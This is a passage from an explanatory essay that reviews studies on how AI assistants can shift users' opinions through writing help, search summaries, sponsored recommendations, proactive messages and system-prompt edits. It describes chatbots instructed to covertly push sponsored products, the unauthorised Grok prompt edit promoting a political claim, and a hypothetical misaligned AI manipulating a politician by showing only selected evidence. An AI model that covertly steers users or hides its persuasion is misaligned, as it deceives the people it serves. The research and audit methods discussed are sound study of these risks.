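A slant can also reach people who read the text. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions, and an AI model turned their ratings, notes or draft into a paragraph. The researchers asked them to edit it until it reflected their opinion, but they left 77% of the paragraphs unchanged and made mostly minor edits to the rest. People would probably take more care over a letter with their name on it. Still, if many people send such paragraphs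 to newspapers or officials, the model's wording will reach readers who have never used the model.

These experiments measured opinions soon after the task, so they can't show whether the effect lasts or builds up. They also required everyone to write about a disputed issue. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out that a slant may not matter much when someone is writing a banal email, so the large effect per person applies only when a relevant subject comes up.

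### Summaries and rankings in search

Someone who searches the web may now see an AI-written summary as well as a list of links. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four disputed health issues. Each page had a summary that stressed benefits, a summary that stressed harms, or no summary.

Both kinds of summary moved people's general attitude to the issue by about a quarter of a standard deviation, in opposite directions. Summaries about harms also moved what people intended to do and which policies they supported, each by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, while summaries about benefits had no detectable effect on either. A summary about harms changed attitudes more when it appeared at the top of the page than in the middle.

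Summaries about benefits changed attitudes more among people who knew less about the issue and among people who trusted AI more. The researchers measured familiarity and trust instead of assigning them at random, so other differences between people could explain this. A summary can influence someone who has already typed in the question, and reading it takes much less time than a nine-minute conversation. But the researchers put a page in front of participants, while a person searching at home may skip the summary or click through to several sources.

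Claims about the political power of search engines are older than AI summaries. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments in which undecided voters used a simulated search engine whose results favoured one candidate. Epstein, Tyagi and Wang (2023), in *What would happen if Twitter sent consequential messages*, say that a single search session could shift voting preferences by as much as 80%. This figure is the increase in the favoured candidate's supporters divided by the number there were before the search. A rise from 50 supporters in 100 people to 90, which is 40 percentage points, would therefore be a shift of 80%.

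Even 40 percentage points would be enormous, and there are good reasons to doubt that real searches have effects that large. Many of the participants were Americans choosing between Australian politicians they barely knew, and the search results were briefly almost their only source of information. When Epstein and Robertson recruited Indian voters during a real election campaign, the effect was much smaller. That fits the small shifts in the AI conversations about Harris and Trump, whom Americans already knew well.

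The experiments are better evidence about obscure elections, where whoever ranks the search results largely decides what a voter learns. An assistant that condenses several articles into one paragraph has even more control, because it also decides which facts to leave out.

### Sponsored recommendations

An assistant that helps people shop could favour companies that pay for promotion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or one of five leading AI models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

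| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

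The detection score is the average, across participants, of the share of books each one named as promoted that really were. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. When the chatbot was trying to persuade them, only 22% of participants reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted.

Hiding the persuasion made it weaker, because a chatbot that has to avoid suspicion cannot persuade as forcefully. Hidden persuasion still nearly doubled the share of sponsored choices compared with the search engine. Labels and a warning reduced persuasion by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

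People's choice of a free e-book is easy to influence. When offered a dollar in place of the book they had picked, between 61% and 70% of participants took the dollar, depending on the condition, so most of them evidently didn't care much which book they got. The experiment therefore shows how far an assistant can steer people with weak preferences, such as those people have about many purchases and perhaps about candidates for minor offices. It doesn't suggest that a chatbot could move 40% of voters from one presidential candidate to another.

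*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), carried by Fast Company Middle East, describes a smaller study that covered a wider range of tasks. The 179 participants, who didn't know the study was about advertising, used an ordinary chatbot, one with hidden advertisements or one with labelled advertisements. A request for a diet and exercise plan, for example, could produce a recommendation for a particular calorie-counting app. Half of the people who received labelled advertisements said they hadn't noticed any advertising language. Tang's slides, *Ads That Talk Back*, report that participants found GPT-4o more helpful with advertisements than without them, so advertisements won't necessarily irritate people enough to make them suspicious.

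Salvi and colleagues note that companies have started to sell advertising around AI conversations, a practice some of them had called "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. It said that the advertisements would be labelled and placed below the answer, would not affect its content, and would not appear next to conversations about politics. By June, Tang and Shin's article listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta as expanding AI advertising.

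In the book experiment, neutral placement hardly changed what people chose, and an advertisement below an answer is much closer to that than to the chatbot that argued for sponsored books. OpenAI's promise to keep advertisers out of the answer therefore protects users more than the label does. The experiments suggest that most users wouldn't notice if a company broke such a promise.

An assistant can affect how much people spend even when no sponsor is involved. ProMarket describes an experiment in which people who took shopping advice from ChatGPT tended to spend more without getting better products.

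### Messages that the assistant sends first

An assistant that only answers questions can't raise a subject the user never mentions, but one that sends notifications or a morning briefing can. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pulse, a set of daily updates for subscribers to its most expensive personal plan. Pulse draws on the user's past conversations and, if they allow it, their calendar and email. Someone who wanted to influence users through such a feature could choose both the topic and the day.

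The most relevant evidence on messages like these comes from social media. On the day of the 2010 American midterms, Facebook sent 61 million users a reminder to vote. Epstein and colleagues cite Facebook's estimate that about 340,000 more people voted as a result, or about one extra voter for every 180 reminders. About 65 million American adults use chatbots daily. If assistants sent all of them an equally effective reminder, about 360,000 more people would vote. If only the half who favoured one party received it, that party would gain about 180,000 votes, close to the estimated national effect of Fox News in 2000.

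An assistant's reminder to vote might well have less effect than Facebook's, because Facebook showed many users the faces of friends who had already voted, and an assistant usually doesn't know who a person's friends are. But a reminder sent only to one party's supporters wouldn't have to change anyone's opinion to affect an election, and each message would look innocent to the person who received it.

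Epstein and colleagues also tested messages meant to change minds. In four experiments, 2,133 American voters read posts on a simulated version of Twitter to learn about two candidates for prime minister of Australia. Some also saw alerts from the company itself, such as one saying that a candidate had just been charged with a crime. The number of people who preferred the candidate the alerts favoured rose by as much as 87%, and only 2.1% of those who saw the alerts realised the content was biased.

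The researchers excluded anyone familiar with either candidate, and nobody in the experiment could check whether the alert was true. A criminal charge is also about as damaging as news about a stranger can be. The result shows that people believe a dramatic alert from a platform when they have no reason to doubt it. In a real election, a journalist or the candidate's campaign would probably learn of such a false alert within hours.

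### One instruction and millions of private conversations

Most assistants follow a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company running the assistant places before each conversation. Editing the prompt immediately changes how the assistant answers everyone, at no cost per user. Retraining the model takes longer but has the same reach. Fox News, by comparison, could spread only as fast as cable companies agreed to carry it.

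Broadcasting is also public. Anyone can watch a channel's evening programme, and a rival campaign can record it and respond the next day. But each user of an assistant sees only their own conversation. If the assistant leaves out an argument, the user has nothing to compare the answer with, and the people who would have made that argument don't know there is anything to respond to.

Epstein and colleagues argue that campaigns can answer each other's billboards and television commercials, so much of the effect cancels out. Campaigns can also compete for a high position in search results, but they can't counteract a change that the platform itself makes to the ranking. Competition may therefore not reduce an assistant's influence as it reduces the effect of most mass persuasion, at least until somebody notices that the assistant is slanted.

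Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X when users tag it. On 14 May 2025, it began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and people noticed almost immediately. xAI said the next day that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation early on 14 May so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

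The case shows how quickly one edit can affect a whole user base, but it was a poor attempt at persuasion. The replies were absurd in context, and some described the claim as contested. They were also public, so users could compare screenshots and see that they were all having the same problem. There was no control group, so nobody knows whether the replies changed any opinions.

A more careful edit would have applied only to questions about South Africa or refugees, and its effects would have been much harder to recognise. Three months earlier, a narrower edit to Grok's prompt had told it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users found the instruction because Grok would show its prompt to people who asked. They could not have found it this way if Grok had kept its prompt secret.

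Outsiders can still find a slant by asking the same questions repeatedly. Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers on an issue favour one side, and a new prompt raises this to 20%. A researcher who collected about 200 answers before the change and 200 after would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% with the same probability would take about 15,000 answers each time. That is still much easier than measuring the effect on the public, because software can ask the questions and nobody has to recruit voters.

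The method has weaknesses that a persuader could exploit. It works only if researchers asked the right question before the change, and it can't detect a slant that was there from the start. A company could also give slanted answers only to selected users, such as undecided voters in one state. Audits run through people's own accounts, like the Princeton study of ChatGPT, could catch this if they included enough of the affected users.

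### What limits the effect

The main limit is that most tasks give an assistant no occasion to express an opinion. An assistant that gave its view on immigration while helping with a spreadsheet would look as broken as Grok did. Fewer than 6% of conversations with Claude were about politics, policy or social issues, and any single policy would account for only a fraction of those.

An assistant's slant can move individual users about as much as in the writing experiments and still barely change average opinion. Suppose 1% of an assistant's users write or ask about a particular policy each month, and its slant moves each of them by 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The average opinion among all users then moves by 0.1 points a month. If 40% of the effect lasts from one month to the next, the total shift levels off at about 0.17 points, or 0.08 points across a country where half the adults use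 the assistant.

This calculation covers only one policy. The same instruction could, at no extra cost, slant the answers on every issue a party cares about. Products also come up in far more tasks than policies do, so there are more opportunities for commercial influence than for political influence.

People also resist persuasion when they recognise it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who received no warning, but by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warned participants also wrote more and argued more during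 the conversations.

The true reduction may be larger than 28%, because DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people for agreeing with a misconception, and some of them would probably have given a lower rating the second time even without a conversation. If this accounted for 0.3 points of the fall in each group, the conversation moved the unwarned group by 0.90 points and the warned group by 0.56, which is 38% less. Either way, the chatbot persuaded people who believed it was working against their party.

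Some people resist an AI's attempts to persuade them without being warned. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, examined transcripts from the experiment in which an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible, and one told it that "the world is much darker" than it thought. Resistance was especially important among those most invested in their theory.

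Warnings had no effect in the autocomplete experiments, but they helped in a visual task described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. Participants sorted patterns of light and dark cells with the help of a simulated AI that always got one kind of pattern wrong. In the second phase, people who had used the AI misjudged that pattern 15% of the time if they had been warned and 24% if they hadn't, compared with 6% for people who had never had its help.

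One plausible explanation is that a warning only helps people who can act on it. People can check a pattern of cells by eye, and they can argue with a chatbot that is making a case, but a half-finished sentence gives them little to check or argue with. If so, warnings would do least to prevent the subtler forms of influence.

Rival assistants are another limit on influence, because a user who gets a strange answer can ask a different company's model. But most American chatbot users use ChatGPT, and even those who also use a competitor rarely have a reason to ask both the same question. Competition therefore limits influence mainly through the few users who compare answers and tell others what they find. This would fail if the leading assistants all had the same slant, because their answers would appear to confirm one another.

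### Whether trust carries over from useful tasks to opinions

People who disagree about these risks often disagree about what happens when a person relies on an assistant for years. The forum essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues against picturing AI persuasion as a salesman talking to a reluctant customer. The essay is about future systems that do every kind of remote work better than people, and it assumes that such a system is trying to make people believe particular falsehoods.

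The essay imagines a politician whose AI adviser has been right many times. The politician once ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI suggests that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. A staff member, a think tank report and letters from voters all seem to support this, but each relied on AI too. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments. It hardly needs to lie, because it can choose which true evidence to show.

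The essay argues that people would believe the AI because doing so usually benefits them. Anyone who double-checked everything would work more slowly and lose to competitors who didn't. A rival AI might expose a falsehood, but according to the essay, it probably wouldn't be in a position to see one, and people probably wouldn't become more careful if one were exposed. The essay claims only that such systems could persuade most people of something "slightly crazy", not that they could persuade people of anything.

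*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* takes the opposite view, that AI is more likely to reinforce existing patterns of exposure and behaviour than to transform how people understand politics. People who follow politics, for example, would use AI to find more of what they already read. Assistants may also become part of ordinary party conflict. DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that Trump has called AI "woke" and that some left-wing organisers have started the QuitGPT movement. If Republicans and Democrats end up using different assistants, each group will mostly hear what it already believes.

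The essay is about much more capable systems that deceive people deliberately, while the sceptics mainly describe how ordinary people will use AI, so both could be right about their own case. But they disagree about whether the trust an assistant earns on practical tasks carries over to disputed questions.

The evidence on that is weak. In the search experiment, summaries about benefits had more effect on people who trusted AI, which fits the essay's account. But people don't trust machines automatically. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, participants changed theirs only about a third of the time.

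Researchers could test this directly by giving randomly chosen people a reliable assistant for several months, then having it make the same slanted claim to them and to people who had never used it. The results would support the essay's view if the regular users changed their opinions more than the new users did, seldom checked the claim elsewhere, and kept their new opinions after a rival assistant contradicted it. They would support the sceptical view if months of reliable help made no difference to how much people's opinions changed.

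Another test would assign people to assistants with opposite slants for a year. If the two groups' opinions and reading habits moved apart, and stayed apart after the slants ended, that would count against the sceptics. If people hardly changed, or switched to an assistant that agreed with them, the result would favour the sceptics' prediction for current assistants.
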